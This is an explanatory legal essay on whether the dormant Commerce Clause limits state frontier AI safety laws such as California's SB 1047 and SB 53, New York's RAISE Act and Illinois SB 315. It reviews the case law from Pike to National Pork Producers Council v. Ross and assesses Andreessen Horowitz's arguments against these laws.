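# The Dormant Commerce Clause objection to state frontier AI laws

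## What the Constitution let states regulate before the AI dispute

The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state power that US courts infer from the Constitution. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Most of the leading cases concern ordinary goods such as milk, beer, melons and pork. Opponents of state frontier AI laws now argue that those laws violate the doctrine. These laws place safety, disclosure or audit duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The reach of the opponents' argument depends on what the doctrine still prohibited by mid-2025, two years after a splintered Supreme Court decision about pig farming narrowed it.

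### How a grant of power became a limit

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce" with foreign nations, among the states and with the Indian tribes. The text places no restriction on the states, but courts infer one from the clause's purpose. On this reading, the framers gave Congress the power so that the country would have a single market, and a state that shuts out its neighbours' goods defeats that purpose whether or not Congress has forbidden it. The limit is called "dormant" because it applies even when Congress has not acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, likewise explains that the rule preserves a national market by preventing protectionism.

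In Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), the Supreme Court struck down New York's steamboat monopoly because it conflicted with a federal statute, but Chief Justice John Marshall also considered the possibility that the power to regulate interstate commerce might belong to Congress alone. By the 1850s the Court was treating the Commerce Clause as a limit on states even without a conflicting federal statute. Some justices have long objected to this because granting a power to one government does not obviously deny it to another. Justice Clarence Thomas has long argued that the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine has no basis in the Constitution's text.

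Congress can override the dormant Commerce Clause, which is unusual for a constitutional rule. It can permit states to do what the courts would otherwise forbid. It can also displace state laws by statute, which lawyers call preemption. A ruling under the dormant Commerce Clause therefore settles who governs only until Congress acts.

### Discrimination, balancing and borders

Nearly everyone accepts the doctrine's anti-discrimination principle, which bars a state from favouring in-state businesses over out-of-state competitors. In City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey (1978), the Court struck down New Jersey's ban on other states' garbage in its landfills, and in Bacchus Imports v. Dias (1984) it rejected Hawaii's tax break for liquor made from local produce. A discriminatory law can survive only if the state shows that it serves a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable non-discriminatory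 alternative exists. States occasionally meet this test, as Maine did in 1986 when the Court upheld its ban on imported live baitfish because they carried parasites that threatened the state's own fish.

Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face a more lenient test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc* (1970). An even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less interference. In *Pike*, an Arizona official had ordered a farming company to stop shipping uncrated cantaloupes out of the state, where it had been sending them to its packing sheds in California. To comply, the company would have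 had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000. The Court ruled for the company, finding that Arizona had only a minimal interest in having the high-quality melons identified as grown there.

In Pike, the Court stressed that the kind of burden mattered more than its size, because Arizona was forcing work to move into the state, which the Court had long treated as close to automatically illegal. The case that established Pike balancing was therefore closer to a discrimination case than its neutral test suggests. The Court also remarked that it was not dealing with "state legislation in the field of safety", where it had long accepted local regulation, or with a law protecting consumers from unfit goods. That remark helps any state that defends a statute as a safety measure, though it gives no immunity. The Court took the phrase from a dissent in Southern Pacific v. Arizona (1945), where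 the majority struck down a limit on train length that Arizona had defended on safety grounds. In 1981 the Court also struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which neighbouring states allowed, because the justices did not believe Iowa's evidence that the longer trucks were more dangerous.

The extraterritoriality principle, that a state may not regulate commerce taking place wholly outside its borders, rests on weaker precedent. Its most quoted statement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982). Illinois required anyone making a takeover bid for a company with certain ties to the state to register the bid 20 days in advance, and its secretary of state could block a bid he found unfair. MITE, a Delaware corporation based in Connecticut, bid for Chicago Rivet, only 27% of whose shareholders lived in Illinois. Justice Byron White wrote that the law directly regulated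 sales between people with no connection to Illinois, and that a state may not do this whether or not the sales have effects within the state. Only four justices supported that passage. The majority instead relied on Pike balancing, reasoning that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere and so had no local benefit to weigh against the burden on their transactions.

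Seven years later, in *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the plurality's language. Connecticut required out-of-state brewers to affirm that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. Massachusetts made brewers post prices a month ahead, so a brewer setting its Massachusetts price for February had to consider what it would charge in Connecticut in March. The majority struck down Connecticut's law, holding that the "critical inquiry" was whether a law's practical effect is to control conduct beyond the state's boundaries, and that judges should ask what would happen if many or all states passed similar laws. The Court added that no state may make an out-of-state merchant seek its approval before doing business in another state. But the Connecticut law also discriminated on its face, since it applied only to brewers who sold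 across state lines, and this second ground later made it easy for the Court to read the case narrowly.

Before that happened, a federal trial judge in Manhattan applied the broad version to the internet. In American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997), Loretta Preska blocked a New York statute that made it a crime to send minors sexual material harmful to them over computer networks. Someone posting a web page in California could not tell where its readers were or keep New Yorkers out, and so would have to follow New York's rule everywhere or risk prosecution. Preska concluded that the statute regulated conduct wholly outside New York, that its burdens exceeded its benefits, and that the internet, like the railways, needed uniform national rules. Her decision is the closest older precedent for the claim that states cannot regulate a borderless technology, but it is a preliminary ruling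 by a single trial judge and binds no other court. Its factual premise has also weakened, because websites can now estimate a visitor's location and block the visitor or adapt what they show. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, concedes that a Pike challenge is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can use such geofencing to separate its markets.

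### The pork case

In November 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner" or from their immediate offspring. That includes keeping a pig where it cannot lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around freely. California imports most of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued. They alleged that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by more than $13, or 9.2%, and require producers to spend $290 million to $348 million in total. They conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, so they could not rely on the anti-discrimination principle.

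In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), or Ross, the pork producers relied mainly on the practical-effect language in Healy. They asked for an "almost per se" rule against any state law that in practice controls commerce elsewhere, even if the law doesn't discriminate. All nine justices refused, which ended the use of Healy's "critical inquiry" as a general test. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read the old price cases as being about deliberate attempts to deprive other states' businesses and consumers of a competitive advantage. He reasoned that many state laws change behaviour elsewhere in a connected national market, so the proposed rule would have endangered laws that everyone accepts as valid.

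The producers' fallback was Pike balancing, and here the Court broke up. The Congressional Research Service sets out who joined what, and the positions come to this:

| Justices | Rule against out-of-state effects | Can courts apply Pike balancing here? | Substantial burden plausibly alleged? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | Reject | No | No | Affirm |
| Barrett | Reject | No | Yes | Affirm |
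| Sotomayor, Kagan | Reject | Yes | No | Affirm |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Reject | Yes | Yes | Vacate and remand |
| Total | 9–0 against the rule | 6–3 yes | 5–4 yes | 5–4 to affirm |

California therefore won even though most justices disagreed with it on each half of the Pike question. Six thought courts could do the balancing, and five thought the producers had alleged a burden heavy enough to balance, but only four held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote was decisive, accepted the allegations of burden but thought no judge could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a commentary in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's earlier remark that such balancing is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

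The lower courts had dismissed the suit before any evidence came in, so the only issue was whether the complaint, taken as true, described a possible violation. Chief Justice John Roberts and the three partial dissenters who joined him would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the producers had stated a claim under Pike, rather than strike down Proposition 12. A summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, describes their position the same way. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly says at one point that five justices agreed that the law "was a substantial burden", when those five had found only that the producers plausibly alleged one. The Arnold & Porter memo makes the opposite error. It presents as the Court's own view a passage in which Gorsuch found no sufficient burden because farmers could comply fully, keep a separate line of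 pigs for California, or stop selling there, but only four justices took that view.

It is unclear how lower courts should treat that passage, as appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina explained in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a stake in the answer. When no single rationale has a majority, lower courts look for the controlling one under a rule from Marks v. United States (1977). Arguably, the four-justice view controls because it was necessary to the result, but a judge who accepted that argument would be following reasoning that five justices rejected.

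It is also unclear whether a Pike claim now requires some hint of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service expects that future challengers will have to allege it, because Gorsuch's majority tied Pike so closely to the anti-discrimination cases, but that seems too strong. According to the same briefing, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wrote that Pike permits at least some challenges to non-discriminatory laws, and Roberts's group of four also rejected the narrower reading, making six justices in all. Such challenges therefore remain possible, but they will rarely succeed on compliance costs alone. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think the best remaining targets are laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state's market or making a separate version for it, and laws whose costs fall disproportionately on consumers elsewhere.

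The justices also left open what happens when states contradict each other. A farmer who meets California's standard also meets every laxer one. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), however, a trucker could not comply with both states' rules at once, because Illinois required curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. Ross did not disturb that result, but Bibb requires an actual conflict between laws, not just a difference in strictness.

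### When the sale itself happens elsewhere

Proposition 12 regulated sales in California, and it affected Iowa farms because the farmers wanted to sell there. To show what Ross did not decide, Mezzina suggests a hypothetical California law against raising pigs cruelly anywhere if the pork later ends up in California. That law would still have a connection to the state, but the act it forbids would take place in Iowa. Gorsuch left room for objections to laws like this. In a footnote, he described the Illinois takeover law in Edgar as one that directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state, and he allowed that such laws might offend the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers" even if the Commerce Clause is not the right basis for the objection. William Jay, another of the panel's lawyers, would rely on the Due Process Clause, which bars a state from punishing people for conduct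 it has no valid connection with.

Minnesota soon provided a test with a 2023 law that penalised manufacturers for excessive price increases on any generic or off-patent drug that reached a consumer in the state. According to the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing*, an increase was excessive if it exceeded 15% in a year or 40% over three years and also came to more than $30 for a month's supply. The fine was $10,000 per violation per day. Manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers, in deals made outside Minnesota, and the wholesalers decide where the drugs go, so a manufacturer could be liable even if it had done everything it could to keep its product out of the state. Unlike the pork farmers, who could leave the market without penalty, a manufacturer that withdrew a drug to avoid the law faced a $500,000 penalty unless it gave up its state licence altogether.

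The manufacturers' trade group won a preliminary injunction in December 2023, and the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed it on June 12, 2025. The next day, the Association for Accessible Medicines attached the ruling to its *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) in a parallel Illinois case. Judge Jonathan Kobes's opinion rests on Minnesota's concession that a Colorado manufacturer would face a penalty for selling drugs to a New Jersey distributor above the permitted price if the drugs ended up in Minnesota. The court held that this controlled prices in other states, which was still forbidden after Ross, and that a challenger need not show discrimination to win on that ground. Minnesota argued that Ross had created a practical presumption in favour of non-discriminatory laws, but the court answered that the justices had not overruled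 the price cases and had never used the word "presumption".

The ruling stood after the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case on August 1, 2025, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker. The two sides then agreed on terms, which Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered on November 21 in the *Order and Final Judgment* (2025). The judgment permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against the association's members over sales made outside Minnesota. It leaves the law in force for sales inside the state, though most manufacturers make few of those.

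Other courts have not all agreed. The Fourth Circuit had reached the same result on a Maryland law in 2018, but the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* reports that a federal judge in Illinois refused in 2025 to block that state's price-gouging law, finding no likely violation of the extraterritoriality principle. A federal court in Colorado dismissed a manufacturer's challenge to a cap on what buyers may pay for drugs dispensed in that state. The manufacturer lacked standing, but the court also noted that the cap applied directly to sales to Colorado consumers and not to the manufacturer's deal with its wholesaler. A state evidently has a much stronger case when it drafts its law to pursue the same end by regulating sales within its borders.

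The Eighth Circuit's reasoning also concerns prices, where the Supreme Court's precedents are strongest. A law that regulates how an out-of-state company makes or tests a product is different. Arnold & Porter, writing for clients who would like the Eighth Circuit's decision to apply more broadly, says it is uncertain whether the decision can be used against non-price regulation.

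## The Andreessen Horowitz argument, 2024 to September 2025

In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz raised a dormant Commerce Clause objection to California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have set safety rules for the largest AI models. At the time, the firm had more than $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds held stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

### SB 1047 and the letter against it

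The version of the bill sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by further training one of those at a cost above $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. For violations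 that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

The 14-page letter that a16z (2024) sent to Wiener on August 2 was mostly about policy. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, complained that the bill was vague, would burden startups and would drive developers out of California. He also argued that it violated the Constitution because its burdens, including those on interstate commerce, were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", citing Pike and the justices who had preserved Pike balancing in Ross. He added that nothing in the bill limited it to developers that did business in California or dealt with Californians.

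Ramaswamy then weakened this second point. Relying on the presumption that state laws apply only within the state, he wrote that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, and that developers could avoid it by leaving. If he was right, a court could not have faulted the bill for regulating beyond California, and most of its burden would have fallen on the state's own companies.

Lawmakers dealt with several of the firm's complaints before they passed the bill at the end of August. They dropped the threat of perjury charges for company officers, limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled, and shielded safety protocols from public-records requests. The final text still defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, with no required link to California.

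Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, but not on constitutional grounds. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and said smaller models might be just as dangerous. He rejected the view that California had no role, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### The turn to the Constitution

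In its next statements, the firm treated the division of power between Congress and the states mainly as a matter of good policy. In January 2025, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments had long regulated how people use technology. He noted that no single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with one is still liable. On February 4, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), Perault proposed that Congress regulate the design, construction and performance of models, while states enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law.

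Perault's reasons in February were mostly economic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a competitive model, and he warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow American developers, especially startups with few or no lawyers. He gave the dormant Commerce Clause one sentence, noting that states may be unable to significantly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. He also raised the option of suspending state AI regulation for a fixed period, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed.

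Congress came close to doing that in the summer. A provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, though its backers later cut the period to five. The firm supported this moratorium, as Perault later said in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation with Ramaswamy and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

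The vote left the firm without a federal statute to displace state laws. Two months later, Perault and Ramaswamy based their case on the dormant Commerce Clause, which does not require one. In the blog post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Vanderbilt law student Thomas Farlow finds it ironic that courts might now use the Commerce Clause to strike down the laws the Senate had voted to protect. The vote does not make those laws immune, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it lifts the limits of the dormant Commerce Clause, and declining to preempt a law is not the same as approving it.

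### The essay of September 2025

On September 2, 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, set out the full argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Few state AI bills openly favour in-state companies, so the objection rests on excessive burdens and out-of-state reach.
2. The bills regulate developers who do their work in other states.
3. Compliance is costly, and the cost falls hardest on Little Tech, the firm's name for startups and open-source developers.
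4. The benefits to residents are doubtful, because the bills demand procedures and don't directly prevent harm.
5. AI developers, unlike pork farmers, cannot avoid the cost by leaving a state, making a separate version for it or raising prices.
6. States should therefore police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the national market for models to Congress.

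The authors apply this to three measures, only one of which, New York's RAISE Act, is a frontier AI law. The legislature had passed it on June 12, and the governor had not yet signed it. The other two are SB 205, a Colorado law that tries to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions about such things as jobs, housing and credit. The authors don't mention SB 1047 or its successor, SB 53, which was also before the California Legislature at the time.

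Their account of Ross explains why so much of the essay is about ways of avoiding the cost. They write that a majority found the burden on pork producers insufficient, but only four justices took that view. They also write that Roberts's group would have invalidated Proposition 12, when it would have sent the case back to the lower court. The first mistake hurts their own side, because treating the four-justice passage as the Court's holding commits them to proving that AI developers lack every option the farmers had. Five justices might not have required that proof.

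### Which developers the laws reach

AB 1018 had no clause limiting it to models developed or deployed in California. Perault and Ramaswamy infer that a developer who trained a model in Washington State and never did business in California could be liable. They make a similar argument about Colorado's law, which has no provision confining it to conduct or sales in the state. That is correct, but the law defines developers and deployers as people doing business in Colorado, so it doesn't cover a company with no connection to the state.

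The RAISE Act is a harder case. The version they criticised, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Deploying a model includes making it foreseeably available for others to use or modify. A Washington company could therefore come under the Act because someone else offered a service in New York built on its base model, even if the two had no contract. The company would then have to meet its duties before deploying the model, and the text does not limit this to deployment in New York. The essay reads the statute fairly on this point.

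However, the duties apply only to a "large developer", which must have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Perault and Ramaswamy mention that the threshold depends on training costs but don't give the figure. Their claim that the states' bills would bind "every open source AI model developer", even one based in another state, is wrong about the RAISE Act, which leaves out nearly all open-source developers.

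They also point to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Because the practice is common, they expect the Act to cover a significant share of the models developed outside New York. The Act does count a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeds $5 million. But a startup that spends $6 million distilling someone else's model has no duties under the Act, because it has not spent $100 million in total.

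The authors also object to the threshold itself, because a company could cross it through training done entirely in other states and could stay below it only by changing what it does there. This seems to be one of their weaker points. States often use a company's total size to decide whether a rule applies, as California's privacy law does with annual revenue, and measuring what a company spends elsewhere is different from telling it what to do there. Their objection to disclosure is stronger, because a company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish its safety practices even though its staff designed them and carried them out entirely outside New York.

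### Costs, and who pays them

Perault and Ramaswamy offer little direct evidence of what the laws would cost developers. They argue that protocols, tests, audits and disclosures are manageable for a company with hundreds of lawyers and onerous for one without a general counsel. Their main figures come from a study that found that after Europe enacted its privacy law, small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. The study is reasonable evidence that broad compliance rules favour incumbents. But the European law applies to small businesses as well as large ones, so it is a better comparison for AB 1018 and the Colorado law than for the RAISE Act, which exempts developers below $100 million.

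The firm answered this point in 2024, when SB 1047 used a similar threshold. Ramaswamy wrote in his letter that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. His evidence was that many of them had raised more than that from investors, which does not show what they spent on training. He also counted only three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, above 3 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a third of SB 1047's computing threshold for a newly trained model. He was right that the number of such models would grow quickly. A few well-funded startups may well cross both thresholds, but they could afford a general counsel.

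The largest sum in Perault and Ramaswamy's essay is a legislative estimate that AB 1018 might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it is not relevant to Pike balancing, which concerns the burden on interstate commerce. According to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*, the state Senate's appropriations committee was adding up what California's own public bodies would spend on audits, staff, training and appeals when they used automated systems. The University of California's health system alone expected more than $40 million in one-time costs and $24 million a year. Those costs are good reasons for a Californian legislator to hesitate, but California would be imposing them on itself.

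AB 1018 also soon became a poor example of a law about AI models. Three days after the essay appeared, senators amended the bill to exclude generative AI systems, according to a California legislative floor analysis. As of August 30, 2026, the bill tracker GovBuddy still listed it as awaiting a final Senate vote.

Some of the burdens the essay describes are not financial. In Ross, Roberts considered the producers' claim that California's rules might harm the pigs' health, and Perault and Ramaswamy argue by analogy that AI safety laws could make AI less safe. They say a small developer forced to study catastrophic risks would have less time to fix ordinary faults that affect more people. Developers might also hold back useful products, because the laws don't require them to assess benefits as fully as risks. Both effects are possible, but Perault and Ramaswamy give no example of either.

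### Whether residents gain anything

Under Pike, courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. The authors write that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contains "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use". They say a malicious developer could keep offering dangerous technology as long as it completed the paperwork.

The text of the RAISE Act contradicts this. It required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, arising in specified ways. It also barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. A malicious developer with perfect paperwork would still have been breaking the law. (The legislature later replaced this text with a new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety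 and Education (RAISE) Act*.)

Perault and Ramaswamy unfairly count the deployment ban as a burden while leaving it out of the benefits. They warn that a New York plaintiff could stop a Washington developer from releasing an open-source model, and they call this a bigger threat than compliance costs. They also overstate the danger, since only the attorney general could sue under the Act. If a third party caused the harm, the developer would be responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

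A more modest version of their argument holds up better. Nobody has shown how much safety protocols and audits reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and rules written for one generation of technology become outdated as the technology changes. Their example is a 1998 child-safety law that names fax as a valid way for parents to give consent. Paul Mezzina, speaking on a panel of appellate lawyers that a16z convened later in 2025, suggested that judges applying Pike look for "red flags", such as severe burdens or highly speculative benefits. A state defending a frontier AI law would have to explain why a disaster that has not happened is more than speculation. But the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, so uncertainty about the benefits is not enough for it to win. In *The Evidence Gap*, an essay from April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledged that judges almost never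 have the data to weigh burdens against benefits well.

### Why a developer might be unable to leave

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have none of the options that let pork farmers avoid following one state's rules everywhere. Their case is strong for open-source models. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot control where people run it. A licence forbidding use in New York would be easy to ignore, and the developer might be liable anyway. The developer would then have to follow New York's rules everywhere or stop publishing its models, and the pork producers' complaint described no choice quite like that.

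Companies that keep a model on their own servers can block users by location. The authors reply that users can easily get around such blocks. But a law based on whether availability was foreseeable need not hold a company responsible for every user who disguises their location, and courts have accepted imperfect geographic separation before. Mezzina recalled a case in which CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on its website's videos. California answered that CNN could detect visitors from the state and show captions only to them. On the same panel, Allon Kedem thought that geofencing might separate the markets for some AI products, but that open-source developers may have no way to do so.

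The firm itself had described companies leaving a market. Ramaswamy's 2024 letter argued that developers might cut California off, citing announcements by Apple and Meta that they would withhold AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Meta's product was a version of Llama, a model family it otherwise published for download. Large companies evidently think they can withdraw from a market, at least to their lawyers' satisfaction.

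A separate version for each state would not help much, because a safety protocol describes a whole model and a company could hardly publish one covering only the risks in New York. In practice, New York's rule would become a national one. But one protocol can satisfy several states unless their demands conflict, and the Court in Ross refused to strike down a law merely because it changed practices elsewhere.

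Finally, Perault and Ramaswamy argue that there is "simply no price to raise" because the leading AI companies all offer free versions of their models. The companies they name, which include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also sell paid versions, and none of them is Little Tech. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might regard free access as just a preferred way of doing business, which Ross does not protect. They answer that a New York statute could then end free access for every American, but they do not show that compliance would cost enough to cause that.

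Together, these arguments are strongest for a developer that publishes its models openly, has spent more than $100 million training them, and has no other connection to the regulating state. Few companies fit that description, and hardly any of those that do are small.

### Development, use and the panel's doubts

The authors therefore conclude that states should regulate uses of AI. They approve, for instance, of a New York proposal to make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Frazier illustrated the distinction in his conversation with them by saying that California may set speed limits and decide who gets a driver's licence, but there would be chaos if it could redesign every car's engine. The analogy is imperfect, because California has set its own emission standards for new cars for decades, although it does so under an exception that Congress wrote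 into federal law.

The distinction between development and use is easy to defend as policy, but it does not follow from the dormant Commerce Clause cases. Courts ask where the regulated conduct takes place and whether the burden on interstate commerce is excessive, and neither question depends on whether a law concerns building a product or using it. When California regulates how a company trains a model in San Francisco, it is regulating conduct within its borders, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. Andreessen Horowitz's own examples also do not divide neatly between development and use. The firm lists discrimination among the harms that states should police, and AB 1018 and the Colorado law are meant to police it. Its real objection is that both measures place duties on the people who build a system as well as on those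 who use it.

They also argue from the sponsors' motives. Some sponsors said they were acting because Congress had not, and Frazier argued that a legislator who admits to taking Congress's role has already exceeded the state's authority. Neither Pike nor Ross contains such a rule. A state can protect its own residents from a danger that Congress has ignored, even if its legislators hope the rest of the country will benefit. The sponsors' statements could still be awkward in court because they make the law's purpose look less local.

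The lawyers on the firm's panel were more cautious than the essay. By then California had enacted SB 53, and Perault asked them about it along with the Colorado law and the still unsigned RAISE Act. He described SB 53 as requiring disclosures from model developers, with no provision limiting it to development or deployment in California. William Jay thought more than one of the three laws barred developers from marketing a model anywhere until they had filed disclosures with the state. He conceded that this might not be a large burden under a balancing test, but called it "the camel's nose into the tent", because a company would need New York's or California's permission to act in a national market.

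His concern recalls the rule in Healy that a state may not make an out-of-state merchant seek its approval before doing business elsewhere. The RAISE Act required a developer to publish its safety protocol and send a copy to state officials before deployment. But the developer did not have to wait for an answer, and the officials had no power to approve or reject the protocol in advance. The older cases do not settle whether a duty to file amounts to a duty to ask permission.

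Kedem raised a more basic problem for challengers. State courts often read broadly worded statutes narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict, so they might apply SB 53 only to models sold, deployed or used in California. None of the three lawyers predicted that a court would strike down any of the laws.

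## Legal scholars' replies and the laws as enacted

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws. These laws differ from the bills that Andreessen Horowitz attacked, and some of the firm's objections no longer apply. Most of the scholars who replied to the firm wrote before the New York and Illinois texts were final, so their arguments also need checking against the statutes.

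### Whom the three laws cover

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer".

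New York adopted both thresholds when it rewrote the RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also adopted them in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6.

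Large developers have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

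Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 315's duties on transparency reports and incidents apply to all frontier developers, although the law firm Akerman wrote in a 2026 alert that SB 315 exempts everyone except large developers. In all three states, the penalties apply only to large developers.

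The main differences between the laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Required link to the state | None stated | Model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York | Similar wording for the filing duty; none in the framework and audit provisions |
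| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing before operating in the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the Act's narrower territorial scope may help it withstand legal challenges. But the phrase that sets this scope was already in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, and Perault and Ramaswamy criticised it there.

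More importantly, New York dropped its ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also dropped the special threshold for distilled models. Perault and Ramaswamy's warnings about a lawsuit blocking a model's release and about the Act spreading through distillation are therefore out of date. But the ban was the best answer to their claim that the Act did nothing to prevent harm. Large developers must still follow safety rules that they write themselves, or face fines. The changes make the burden under Pike smaller and the benefit harder to prove.

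### Effects elsewhere and conduct elsewhere

David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, thinks it is normal for one state's rules to change what companies do in others. His example in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) is Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which covers companies doing business in the state. Like the pork farmers, these companies will have to follow the state's rules if they want its customers. After Ross, he argues, such effects are "a predictable by-product of state autonomy" and do not make a law unconstitutional.

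Rubenstein also notes that the pork producers sued only after Congress had repeatedly declined to pass the uniform rule they wanted. Gorsuch treated this as a reason for judges to use "extreme caution" before striking down a state law. Andreessen Horowitz is in much the same position, since it turned to a constitutional argument after the Senate rejected the moratorium.

*Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the free-market R Street Institute, answers that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is. That is probably true, but the pork market was also national, and the pork producers' claim still failed.

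Rubenstein chose an easy case, however. Colorado's law covers only companies that do business in the state, while SB 53 has no such requirement. Arnold & Porter's December 2025 memo distinguishes laws that merely affect other states from laws that directly regulate conduct there. A state has a fairly strong legal position when it regulates AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within its borders. A law that treats conduct the same wherever it occurs may still be unconstitutional as applied to conduct in other states, especially conduct that has little effect in the state that passed the law.

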